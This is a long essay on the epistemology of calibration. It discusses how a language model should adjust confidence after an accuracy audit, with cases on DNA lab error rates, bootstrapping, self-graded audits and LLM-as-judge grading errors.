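This works well for eyesight. Suppose you think it equally likely that the wall in the next room is red or not. You look, and it appears red, so you become confident that it is. Then you learn that your colour vision does no better than chance in these conditions, and go back to 50%. This is consistent with probability theory, because even before looking, you thought the wall was likely to be red if it looked red, but only 50% likely if you also learned that your colour vision was no better than chance.

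Reasoning is different because Bayesians usually describe a rational believer as having a view, before learning anything, about what every possible body of evidence would support. That view doesn't come from the believer's later reasoning, so news that the later reasoning was faulty gives no reason to change it. Schoenfield observes that, on this account, it is odd to say a pilot should abandon her view of what the gauges support because of the altitude at which she thought about them.

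To treat reasoning as an instrument, we have to suppose that the believer starts out unsure what the evidence supports. Before weighing the treaty page, the model considers it equally likely that the probability of 1871 given the page is 95% or 5%. Its confidence in 1871 is therefore 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 50%. It then weighs the page and gets the result "this page favours 1871". The audit found that such results are right five times in six, so the model's confidence in 1871 should rise to 5/6 × 0.95 + 1/6 × 0.05, or 80%. This use of the audit follows the ordinary laws of probability.

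This account undermines itself. According to the calculation, the rational confidence in 1871 given the page alone, before any weighing, is 50%. But "this page favours 1871" means that it is rational, given the page alone, to be confident in 1871. So the page favours neither year, and the result "this page favours 1871" is false. A model that had thought this through would know that, and couldn't sincerely reach the result. Schoenfield attributes the problem to two incompatible uses of "rational", which describes what the instrument is supposed to detect and also governs how the believer should use the instrument.

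Her proposed remedy is to change what the instrument detects. She distinguishes a person's instantaneous opinion, which they could give within a few seconds, from their reflective opinion, which they would reach after careful and unlimited thought. Before doing any calculations, the pilot has no instantaneous opinion about what the gauges support, but her reflective opinion may already be definite. By reasoning, the pilot finds out what her reflective opinion is, and she normally treats it as an expert's. When she learns about the altitude, she stops deferring to it and goes back to having no opinion. She never has to be unsure about what rationality requires.

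Schoenfield uses a comparison to explain how reflective opinions can change without new evidence. A person's "paper credences" are the opinions they would have after reading every piece of paper within arm's reach. If someone moves a newspaper with a forecast of rain to the other side of the room, the person's paper credence in rain changes, although they have learned nothing about the weather. Similarly, the pilot can't come to the conclusion in the air that she would have come to on the ground.

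Schoenfield presents this as a sketch of what she does when she gives up a belief for such reasons, not as a theory of ideal rationality. But it fits an audit well, because auditors check whether answers are right, not whether they are rational. The model can treat its conclusion about the treaty as a reading from an instrument with a known record. Starting from even odds, it becomes 80% confident in that conclusion.

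It is often hard to tell whether an error comes from eyesight or from reasoning. A smudge on the treaty page makes the page weaker evidence for 1871. If the model does badly on smudged pages, the smudge is also a reason to doubt its reading. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that such overlap is normal. Suppose there are wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office, and you aren't sure how strongly they suggest that he carves wood there. If you then learn that he does, you should become more confident that the shavings were strong evidence of it. So the same fact can bear on a claim both directly and through what it indicates about what the evidence supports. They conclude that we should classify these routes, rather than the pieces of evidence, as first-order or higher-order.

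### The page weighed correctly and incorrectly

We can compare the views in two cases, one where the page favours 1871, as the model judged, and one where it favours 1877 and the model was wrong. The figures show how confident the model should be in 1871 after the audit.

| View | The page favours 1871 | The page favours 1877 |
|---|---|---|
| Steadfast | 95% | 5% |
| Level-splitting | 95%, while doubting that the page supports it | 5%, with similar doubts about 1877 |
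| Total evidence | Between 80% and 95% | Well below 80% |
| Calibrationism about the model's own answer | 80% | 80% |
| Reasoning as an instrument, from even odds | 80% | 80% |

Smithies would give the steadfast answers by ideal standards, and something closer to the calibrationist ones for fallible thinkers.

The steadfast view doesn't excuse a model that misjudged the page, but such a model can't follow the view, just as Ana couldn't follow Evidential Calibration. If the model tries, it will remain 95% confident in the wrong year.

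The two sides can agree on all the probabilities. Both can accept that the audit makes no difference to a perfect judge of the page, and that it should lower the confidence of a colleague who knows only the model's answer. They disagree about which of these people to compare the model with when deciding what it ought to believe. Steadfasters and level-splitters choose the perfect judge, because the model has the same evidence. Calibrationists choose the colleague, because the model can't check its own weighing of the page any better than the colleague can.

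The dispute is substantive, because the two sides also disagree about a model that weighed the page correctly and then lowered its confidence to 80%. On the steadfast view, the model made a mistake, because it had good evidence for 1871 and didn't make full use of it. Calibrationists think it responded well to what it knew about itself, although Christensen would add that it still fell short of something rationality requires.

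Steadfasters are right that the model does worse by lowering its confidence in that case, since a right answer scores worse at 80% than at 95%. But the model doesn't know whether it weighed the page correctly when it sets its confidence, and it was just as convinced of the 80 answers that were wrong. It could justifiably stay at 95% only if it had some other sign that it had judged this page well.

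## How a new check on the belief combines with the audit

One such sign would be new evidence about the treaty, such as an entry in a published register or an archivist's reading of the original. The model would still need the audit after checking the answer this way, because checks can be wrong too, and how far to trust a check depends partly on how likely the answer was to be right beforehand.

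The model has already used some of the information about a particular case. For example, the shape of the last digit on the page helped raise its confidence to 95%. If the model cited that shape as a reason to go back up from 80%, it would be counting the same evidence twice.

Other facts describe the conditions in which the model made its judgement, such as whether the scan was clear or blurred. As with the sharp and smudged pages, these facts help determine which hit rate the model should start from.

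A fresh check is a new observation, made after the model has answered, that would probably have come out differently if the answer were wrong. Looking up the treaty in the register is an example.

Whether a check is fresh depends on what the model did during the audit. Suppose the model compares the last digit of the date with other digits on the page. This is a fresh check if the model never did it during the audit. If it made the comparison before every audited answer, the 80% already includes any accuracy the comparison adds.

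### Updating the hit rate

A fresh check changes the odds that the answer is right by the following rule.

new odds = old odds × P(check confirms | answer right) / P(check confirms | answer wrong)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If the register confirms 95% of the model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 9.5. At 80% confidence, the odds in favour of 1871 are 4 to 1. If the register confirms the date, the odds rise to 38 to 1, or about 97%.

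Suppose the model just reads the page again. It also repeats 95% of its right answers, but it repeats 70% of its wrong ones, because whatever misled it the first time is still there. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.36, so the model's confidence should rise from 80% to about 84%.

| Check | Right answers confirmed (of 320) | Wrong answers confirmed (of 80) | Share of confirmed answers that are right |
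|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 304 | 8 | 97% |
| Same model, asked again | 304 | 56 | 84% |

Asking the same model ten more times may not help either, because the 56 repeated errors may come from smudges that it misreads the same way every time. A different model is a better check only if it tends to make different mistakes.

The second reading is much more useful when it disagrees with the first. The model fails to repeat 5% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so a different answer divides the odds by six and lowers its confidence in 1871 to 40%. If the register fails to confirm the date, the model's confidence should drop to about 18%.

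The audit lowers the odds that the belief is true by a factor of 4.75, both before and after the check. A model that did not adjust for the audit would start from 95%, or 19 to 1, and reach 180 to 1, or 99.4%, after the register confirmed the date. It would then put the chance of error at about one in 180, when it should be one in 39.

The rate at which a check confirms wrong answers must be measured on answers the model got wrong. A program that compares dates might catch 90% of randomly inserted errors but far fewer of the model's own, because the model is most likely to make mistakes on pages the program would also misread.

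### The dispute over DNA laboratories

Forensic scientists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether a general error rate matters in a particular case. A laboratory that reports a match between a suspect's DNA and a sample from a crime scene may have mixed up or contaminated the samples, or misread the result. Laboratories take proficiency tests, in which they compare samples whose origin the test's organizers know. These tests are a kind of audit, although they don't usually measure confidence.

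*Ensuring High Standards of Laboratory Performance*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 1996 report on DNA evidence, opposed combining an error rate from such tests with the probability of a coincidental match. According to the chapter, the question is whether the laboratory made a critical error in the case at hand, not how often laboratories make errors over time. The risk in one case depends on factors such as the number of samples and the analyst's skill, and no simple equation turns these into a probability.

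The committee also doubted that anybody could measure the rate well enough. If a laboratory passed 1,000 tests without a false match, its true rate could still be as high as 0.30%, at 95% confidence. With one false match, the limit would be 0.47%. A jury might think the first laboratory much better, although the difference could easily be luck. Pooling the results of many laboratories would give a larger sample, but it would penalise good laboratories for the errors of bad ones.

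Finally, laboratories investigate their errors and change their procedures. The company Cellmark reported two false matches in 125 test samples in 1988 and 1989, found the causes, and changed how it handled samples. It then made no errors in 450 tests through 1994. The committee thought it plainly wrong to pool all 575 tests and report 0.35% as Cellmark's current error rate.

The committee's preferred safeguard was a second test. It recommended dividing samples as early as possible so that different people, preferably in a different laboratory, could repeat the work. They could then test directly whether the match was false, so there would be no need to argue about error rates.

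Koehler (1996), in *Conveying the Probative Value of DNA*, called the argument against using general rates an extreme form of the base-rate fallacy. If that argument were sound, we should expect nearly all newlyweds to stay married, since each couple can point to how much they love each other. A laboratory can likewise always point to something favourable, such as an experienced analyst or clean samples, but not every laboratory can have a below-average error rate.

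Koehler accepts that such details are relevant when data show that they go with fewer errors, but whoever appeals to them should supply the data. A laboratory's own record is better than the industry's if it is long enough, but ten correct matches out of ten are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. By the same standard, a model that dismissed its audit because the treaty scan was clear would need some record of doing better on clear scans.

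By the committee's method, 450 tests without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.66%, so they don't rule out 0.35%. The example is also less reassuring because Cellmark later admitted, in 1995, that it had switched samples and wrongly reported that a rape defendant's DNA matched (Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, 2003, *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*).

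Their main contribution is a formula for how much a reported match is worth. Let r be the probability that an unrelated person has the same DNA profile by coincidence, and f the probability that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ. Assume that it always reports a true match. If the suspect is the source of the sample, a report of a match is certain. If not, the report can come about through coincidence, with probability r, or through an error when the profiles differ, with probability f(1 − r). The likelihood ratio is therefore

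1 / [r + f(1 − r)].

However small r is, a match can't multiply the odds by more than 1/f. Suppose one person in a billion has the profile and the laboratory falsely reports a match one time in 1,000. The match then multiplies the odds by about 1,000, not by a billion. If the other evidence already favours the suspect by 2 to 1, the odds rise to about 2,000 to 1. But if the police found the suspect by searching a large database, and the odds were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, the match only makes them about even.

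With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a match reported by a laboratory with a 1% false-positive rate would be right only about one time in eleven. Thompson and colleagues use the term "false positive fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that the 1% rate makes the match 99% certain.

A second test helps. If two independent tests each have a one in 100 chance of a false positive, the chance that both give one is one in 10,000. But a second test can't detect contamination that happened before the sample was divided, and it may repeat an error of interpretation. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa convicted Timothy Durham of rape, partly on DNA evidence, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA fully from the rapist's, and mistook the mixture for one man's profile, which happened to match Durham's. Another analyst could have looked at the same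 mixture and made the same mistake. Later tests excluded Durham, and he left prison in 1997.

Kaye raises a similar problem in *FA Error Rate and PCAST Report* about firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet. In one study their false-positive rate was 1.52%. If a second examiner's errors were independent of the first's, both would be wrong 0.0231% of the time, but independence might require that the second examiner not know the first one's conclusion. The study also supports the committee's worry about pooling. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches, so the average overstates the error rate for most examiners and greatly understates it for those five.

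The committee was right that the question concerns this case, that circumstances change the risk, and that a good second test is worth more than a long argument about averages. But the general rate still matters. Someone without a second test has to start from some estimate of the risk, and someone with one needs to know how often it would repeat the first test's error. According to *Forensic DNA Evidence*, the National Research Council agreed in a later report, published in 2009, that it is vital to know how often forensic tests go wrong.

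Courts may have other reasons to insist on evidence specific to the defendant. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that this requirement reflects moral and political values, including personal autonomy, rather than a scientific principle. Those values may matter in a criminal trial, but they give the model no reason to be more confident about the date of a treaty.

### The broken leg

A well-known example from psychology shows a single fact overriding the statistics. Paul Meehl's 1954 book compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, which often do better. But Meehl also described a case where we should overrule the formula. As *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) retells it, a statistical model predicts who will go to the cinema, and we learn that one of the people it expects to go has a broken leg. However accurate the model is on average, we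 can predict that this person won't go.

This is still an ordinary update. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that the person will go, and broken legs are a thousand times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go. The odds drop from 9 to 1 in favour of going to 9 to 1,000, which is less than 1%. The formula's 90% hardly matters now because the new fact is such strong evidence and the formula hadn't taken it into account.

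The model could also learn a fact about the treaty that overrides its hit rate. If it learned that one of the two states didn't exist until 1873, it should give up the 1871 date, whether its hit rate was 70%, 80% or 90%.

People see "broken legs", or special reasons to override a formula, where there aren't any. In a 1996 article, Grove and Meehl discuss clinicians who say that statistics are irrelevant because each patient is unique. They imagine a patient who asks how many people die from a dangerous operation, and a doctor who replies, "Do you want to be a mere statistic?" The patient would be right to object, since the doctor can't say in advance whether this patient will survive. Grove and Meehl concede that deciding which group's figures apply is a real problem. They are less sympathetic to clinicians who think the unfavourable studies don't apply to them personally. If only one or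 two clinicians in a hundred have beaten the formula, a clinician needs a record of their own predictions to claim to be one of them.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well people make exceptions when mistakes have serious consequences. In a large US city, judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial receive an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. Overriding it might help, because a judge can observe things in court that aren't in the algorithm's data. The researchers compared the rate at which each judge's released defendants missed court or were rearrested with the rate the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. Matching the share released meant that judges wouldn't look better or worse at predicting just because they were stricter or more lenient than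 the algorithm.

One difficulty was that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. But the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources than the other judges. The less successful judges tended to give too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another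 defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

A judge whose overrides do harm overall may still be right about many defendants, so these figures, which describe judges, don't show that 90% of claimed exceptions are false. People can also use outside information well. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes an experiment in which business students, asked to continue a series of numbers, made good use of accurate rumours and soon spotted the false ones.

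In the bail study, the two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Neither group was noticeably more experienced. So a judge's willingness to override the algorithm was a poor guide to whether the override was a good decision.

The auditors could test the model in the same way. They could show it its hit rate, let it mark the answers it thinks are exceptions, and count how many of those are right. If it marks 100 of its 400 answers and 80 are right, its exceptions are no better than the rest. If 98 are right, it has information that the overall rate doesn't reflect.

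### When the audit hardly matters

The stronger a new check is, the less it matters which hit rate the model started from. Before the model looks in the register, its confidence differs by 20 points depending on whether it uses the hit rate for the scans or the one for the dates. If the register confirms 1871, a model that started at 70% should be about 96% confident, and one that started at 90% should be about 99% confident. The gap is then only three points, even though the reference class problem is still unsolved.

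A machine-checked proof can almost eliminate the disagreement. A program such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, regardless of how convincing the proof looks. Suppose a model says it has proved a conjecture, and such claims are right only 10% of the time. Suppose also that the program accepts every correct proof and one in a million wrong ones. If it accepts this proof, the odds that the claim is right rise from 1 to 9 to about 111,000 to 1. If the model's claims were right 60% of the time, the odds would rise to 1.5 million to 1. In both cases, the probability is above 99.999%, so a poor audit is no reason for serious doubt.

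But Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that this statement means the same as the conjecture, so Khaitan and colleagues required a separate check of the match in their study of open conjectures. Suppose that nobody does this, and that when a model's claim is wrong, Lean has a one in 100 chance of accepting a valid proof of some other, easier statement. As with DNA, the larger source of error limits how much the result can raise the odds, and acceptance now multiplies them by only about 100. A claim that started with a 10% chance of being right then has about a 92% chance, and one that started at 60% has a chance of over 99%. The audit therefore matters again until somebody compares the formal statement with the conjecture.

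## Whether a model can grade its own audit

In the treaty audit, the auditors measured a hit rate of 80% by marking the model's answers against a key that did not come from the model. Making such a key takes time, and letting the model mark its own answers would be much quicker. Philosophers have studied a simple version of self-marking, in which someone checks a fuel gauge against its own readings, and most of them agree that this can't show the gauge is reliable.

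### Ten right out of ten

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works and has no other way of telling how much fuel is in the tank. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. Because her belief matches the reading, she concludes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she concludes in the same way that it was right again. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings, and she infers that the gauge is reliable. This is bootstrapping, which means using a source's own outputs to build a record that seems to show the source is reliable.

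Vogel was arguing against reliabilism. The gauge works, so a reliabilist seems to have to say that each of Roxanne's beliefs is justified, including the last one. According to Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that many other theories have the same problem. Cohen concluded that a theory permits bootstrapping whenever it lets people trust a source before they have any reason to think it reliable.

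Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, places Roxanne's mistake on the first day, when she believes the reading, rather than in her final step from ten readings to the gauge in general. Ten correct readings would be excellent evidence that the gauge is reliable if she really had them. Barnett supposes that the gauge has five possible readings, so a gauge that picked one at random each time would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries. Anyone entitled to believe that all ten readings were correct is therefore entitled to conclude that the gauge is reliable.

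Barnett argues that, as in Guess Calibration, confidence in an unchecked source should equal its expected reliability. If a source answers yes-or-no questions and is equally likely to be perfect or just guessing, its expected reliability is 75%. Someone who gives each answer 75% confidence expects three-quarters of the answers to be right, just as they did before asking anything, so they have learned nothing about the source. The source's record would look better than they expected only if they gave its answers more than 75% confidence.

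Suppose the model gave its 400 answers at 95% confidence. If it marks each answer by whether it believes it, it will mark all 400 right, and its 100% hit rate will make it seem underconfident. If it instead counts each answer as 0.95 of a right answer, the total is 380, a hit rate of 95%, and it will seem perfectly calibrated. It would get the same results even if only 20% of its answers were right.

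Asking the model whether it is reliable doesn't help either. In another of Barnett's cases, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" Knights and knaves both say yes, and so do half of the fools. If the three types were equally likely beforehand, a yes raises the probability that the stranger is a knight from 33% to 40%, and raises the probability of a knave by the same amount. The stranger's expected reliability therefore stays at 50%.

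### The doctor's perfect record

Roxanne had no evidence about whether her gauge was reliable. The same reasoning looks worse in someone who has evidence of being unreliable, such as Anton, the anaesthesiologist who thinks mushrooms have cut his reliability to 60%. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine him choosing doses for many more patients. On the level-splitting view, he should be confident in every dose that his evidence really supports, while doubting that his evidence supports it.

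Suppose Anton treats twenty patients, weighs the evidence correctly each time, and then reviews his notes, judging each decision by how confident he is in it. If he is 95% confident in each, he expects about 19 to be right, although he had expected 12 because of the mushrooms. A doctor who is right 60% of the time would get at least 19 right only about once in 1,900 such runs. Anton concludes that the mushrooms can't have affected him. He is correct, because they were porcini, but he reached that conclusion without anyone checking the doses.

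Horowitz takes this as an argument against level-splitting, because the view gives Anton every premise he needs. A level-splitter could let him be sure of each dose but not let him combine the doses into a track record. That is hard to defend, since he would have to believe both that nearly all these decisions were right and that he generally gets four in ten wrong. On the calibrationist view, Anton is 60% confident in each dose, so he expects 12 to be right and has no surprising success to explain.

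The argument counts heavily against level-splitting in cases like Anton's, where the doubt comes from evidence about how often the believer is right. It doesn't rule out every mismatch between a belief and the believer's opinion of it. *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) argues that some beliefs are rational even though the believer thinks they aren't, and that the usual examples are irrational for a deeper reason.

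Calibrationism may not stop all bootstrapping either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear whether Evidential Calibration stops someone from bootstrapping if they begin with no evidence about their reliability. A newly trained model that nobody has audited could be in that position.

### Tests that nobody can fail

Titelbaum proposes a principle that covers these cases, and illustrates it with a king who has heard that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a great seducer. The king orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is true and to invent convincing ones if it is false. All the stories Giacomo tells are true, but the king has no more reason to believe the rumour than before, because he would have heard equally convincing stories if it were false.

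Titelbaum calls an inquiry "no-lose" if the inquirer begins without justification for a claim, knows that the inquiry won't justify the claim's denial, and knows that the inquiry will justify the claim if it is true. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification should not allow such inquiries.

For degrees of confidence, the principle follows from the laws of probability. Let R be the claim that a source is reliable. Before the test,

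P(R) = P(R | good result) × P(good result) + P(R | bad result) × P(bad result).

If a good result is certain, the second term is zero and P(R | good result) = P(R). A test the source could not have failed therefore can't support it.

I think Vogel raised the most serious objection. The process by which people come to believe that they are conscious could never lead them to believe that they aren't, yet it surely gives them knowledge. Titelbaum replies that conscious people always have justification for believing that they are conscious, so the process doesn't take them from ignorance to justified belief, as a no-lose inquiry would.

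A method might provide knowledge even if it would never reveal its own failures. Melchior (2020) accepts something like this in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*. On Melchior's view, a method that would confirm a claim even if the claim were false can still provide knowledge of it, but cannot be used to check it. An audit is a check, so one can accept that such a method provides knowledge and still reject an audit that the model could not fail.

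### What the marking has in common with the answers

Most self-graded audits are not as hopeless as Roxanne's, because a model's grading can differ a little from its answering. How much an audit can detect depends on which errors the model makes in both.

If the model uses its original answers as the key, it can find only clerical errors, such as a program recording the wrong letter. If it answers every question again and uses the new answers as the key, it can also catch some slips. In the earlier example, the model repeated 304 of its 320 right answers and 56 of its 80 wrong ones. Marking the audit this way would give a score of 360 out of 400, or 90%.

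The model could also answer each question many times and use the majority answer as the answer key. Suppose it misreads 56 pages the same way nearly every time, and the majority is right on all the other questions. This key is more accurate than a single second answer, but it makes the model look better calibrated than it is, because it no longer marks any right answers wrong and still misses the 56 stable errors.

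| Answer key | Wrong answers caught (of 80) | Right answers marked wrong (of 320) | Reported hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original answers | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| A second answer from the model | 24 | 16 | 90% |
| The majority of many answers | 24 | 0 | 94% |
| The true answers | 80 | 0 | 80% |

With the majority as the key, a model that is overconfident by 15 points seems to be overconfident by one.

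Alternatively, the model could write the labels and people could approve them later. The reviewers can catch obvious errors, such as a treaty dated before one of the states existed. They are likely to miss a plausible wrong date if they see the model's label before they look at the page, and they will miss any error they would have had to look up. If the labels match the model's answers and the reviewers correct only 20 of the 80 wrong ones, the model is scored as correct on 380 of 400 answers and seems perfectly calibrated. To check how reliable the approvals are, the auditors could ask other people to label a sample of pages without seeing the model's labels.

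A related model, such as an earlier version of the same one, can do little harm as a grader if it only compares answers with a sound key, though it may sometimes fail to recognise a match. The relationship matters much more if the grader has to judge answers without a key, because it can then catch errors that only the audited model makes, but not errors that both make. If both models misread an old-fashioned 7 as a 1, the grader will accept the misreading 1871 as correct. The auditors can't tell how many errors the models share from how often they agree, so they need at least some questions with a sound key from another source.

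Human labellers can share a model's errors too. Suppose the labellers look up treaty dates in a popular reference book that was also in the model's training data, and the book misprints 1877 as 1871. The audit can still catch misread digits and bad arithmetic, because the labellers are unlikely to make the same mistakes. But if the model repeats the misprint, the labellers will mark it correct. They will also mark the model wrong if it reads 1877 correctly from the treaty itself, so an error in a shared source can make the model's measured accuracy too low or too high.

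### Why a bad result counts for more

A self-graded audit can still reveal problems. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines someone who tests their own colour vision by looking at coloured cards and judging each by how it looks. If the colours seemed unstable, that would be a reason for doubt. Cohen allows that stable colours are some evidence of good colour vision, but not enough to show that it is reliable. Someone to whom red things always looked green could take the whole test without noticing anything odd.

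If the model reads the treaty page twice and gets 1871 and then 1877, we can tell without an answer key that at least one reading is wrong. If two runs disagree on a share d of the questions, their average error rate is at least d/2. There is no corresponding upper limit, because even if the runs never disagree, every answer could be wrong.

The lower limit is often too low to reveal overconfidence. In the table, the model's second answers differ from its first on 40 of the 400 questions, or 10%. This proves only that the average error rate is at least 5%, which is consistent with 95% confidence. If the answers had differed on 120 questions, the average error rate would have been at least 15%, which would prove that a model with 95% confidence in every answer was overconfident.

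A bad mark can reveal a mistake even if the model has no reason to trust the grader. If the model dates a treaty to 1871 and later marks that answer wrong, it has made a mistake either in answering or in marking. This holds only if it understood the question the same way both times. The states might have signed the treaty in 1871 and ratified it in 1877, and the model might have been thinking of the signing first and the ratification later. The second run might also have used a poorer copy of the page, in which case the conflict is weak evidence about the first reading.

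A good result is weaker evidence of accuracy when consistent errors were more likely beforehand. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be accurate, erratic or consistently wrong. Accurate and consistently wrong models pass a consistency test 90% of the time, and erratic ones pass 10% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the model is accurate from 33% to 47%, while a failure lowers it to 9%. If the auditor had instead given consistent error only a 2% chance and split the rest evenly between the other two, a pass would raise the probability of accuracy from 49% to 87%. A good result can therefore justify a lot of trust in some models, but a model that reads scans is a poor candidate for that trust if most of its errors are stable, like the 56 above.

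### Every test relies on something

Holding the model to this standard may seem unfair, because people can't meet it either. The human labellers rely on their eyes and memories, and any test of those would also rely on somebody's eyes and memory. Wright (2011) presents this as a dilemma in *Frictional Coherentism*. If we must know that perception is reliable before we can learn from it, it is hard to see how we could ever find out, since our evidence comes from perception. If we needn't know this first, we seem free to bootstrap, using perception to establish its own reliability. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

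Melchior thinks people's trust in their senses comes from a complicated kind of bootstrapping. Children form beliefs about the world in their first year, but can't form full beliefs about how their senses represent it until they are about four. When they come to believe that their senses are reliable, they rely on what they have already learned through them. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, also think a blanket ban on such reasoning would go too far, and that modest restrictions are enough.

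According to Melchior, Michael Bergmann holds that bootstrapping, or using a source to establish its own reliability, is harmless when nobody doubts or should doubt the source, but not when the source is in question. In an audit the model's confidence is in question, so the auditors can't justify letting the model grade itself by trusting that confidence.

The regress stops if we ask whether a test is independent of a particular error, rather than of everything. Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick. She would need her eyes to read it, just as she needs them to read the gauge, but a stuck needle on the gauge wouldn't affect the dipstick. The dipstick is therefore an independent test of the gauge. It would be a poor test of her eyesight, for which she could ask a friend to read the gauge to her. In general, a test is independent of a suspected error to the extent that

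P(good result | error present) < P(good result | error absent).

Nobody has to test the friend's eyesight as well unless there is some reason to doubt it, which is Vavova's modest rule applied to tests. Sliwa and Horowitz likewise treat a method as reliable until there is evidence against it. They admit this has the awkward consequence of treating someone with no evidence about their own reliability like someone with a long and perfect record. The two may start with the same confidence, but five errors in the next ten answers should lower a model's confidence much more if it has no record than if it has already given thousands of correct answers.

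By this standard, one audit can be independent of some errors and not others. Labellers who look up the treaty in the misprinted book provide an independent test of whether the model misreads digits, but not of whether it has learned the book's mistakes. If the auditors suspect the book, they can consult the original treaty. But they may not suspect it, so it is safer to draw the answer key from several unrelated sources. If the book gives 1871 and a government register gives 1877, the auditors will know that at least one is wrong, even if they had no reason to doubt either.

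## What experiments show about errors in graders and answer keys

Suppose the treaty audit has no answer key, so the auditors ask a grader to judge each of the 400 answers on sight. If the grader accepts all 320 right answers and 60 of the 80 wrong ones, the auditors will report a hit rate of 95%. The model will look perfectly calibrated, just as it did when human reviewers missed the same number of errors.

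### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The auditors can undo this if they know how often the grader goes wrong. Let h be the true hit rate, a the share of right answers that the grader accepts (its sensitivity), and b the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its specificity). The reported hit rate is

r = ha + (1 − h)(1 − b),

so the true one is

h = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

In the example, a is 1 and b is 0.25, so h is 0.20/0.25, or 80%.

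In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, for audits graded by language models. They point out that a grader's mistakes can raise or lower the measured hit rate. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones overstates any hit rate below 75% and understates any above it. With that grader, the treaty model's 80% would come out as 78%.

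People still have to mark some answers by hand to find a and b. In one of their illustrations, Lee and colleagues need about 200 human-marked answers to get a 95% confidence interval less than ten points wide. They also tried the correction with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they tested, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

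Ignoring a poor grader can give a more precise estimate than correcting for its errors. Suppose people mark 100 of the treaty answers, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. The hit rate estimated from these marks alone has a standard error of 4 points. If the auditors instead use the marks to correct the lenient grader's 95%, the standard error is about 9 points. When the true hit rate is 80%, the formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that a grader equally good at recognising right and wrong answers has to be correct about 89% of the time before it improves on the human marks alone.

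The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the human-marked sample as on the rest of the audit, which can be far from true.

### Grading with and without the key

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had an unusually good answer key, which they computed from 45,441 device records. Their 755 questions covered quantities such as the median efficiency of a certain kind of perovskite solar cell. Six systems answered every question, giving 4,530 answers. One worked from memory, four searched the literature for relevant passages, and one could also query the database of device records. All six used the same small open model, Qwen3-14B, to write their answers, and only 20.4% of the answers were right.

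Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3-14B itself and the smaller Qwen3-8B then graded the answers. Each worked under three conditions: with the correct answer, with up to eight retrieved passages plus any database queries and their results, and with only the question and the answer to be graded.

| Grader | What it had | Agreed with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Reported hit rate |
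|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| | Passages | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | Neither | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 88.4% | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| | Passages | 67.7% | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| | Neither | 55.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 85.0% | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Passages | 70.5% | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
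| | Neither | 49.2% | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made almost no grading mistakes when it had the answer key. Without the key, it agreed with the truth 84.9% of the time, only 5.3 points more than the 79.6% a grader would get by marking every answer wrong. Qwen3-14B, grading its own answers without the key, did much worse than that baseline and reported more than twice its true hit rate.

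The passages barely helped Claude Opus, because eight excerpts aren't enough to work out a median over hundreds of papers. The hit rate it reported, 20.8%, was very close to the true rate, but only because its mistakes cancelled out. It rejected a third of the right answers and accepted about the same number of wrong ones, so about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. A calibration curve built from these grades would be accurate only if the mistakes also happened to cancel at every level of confidence.

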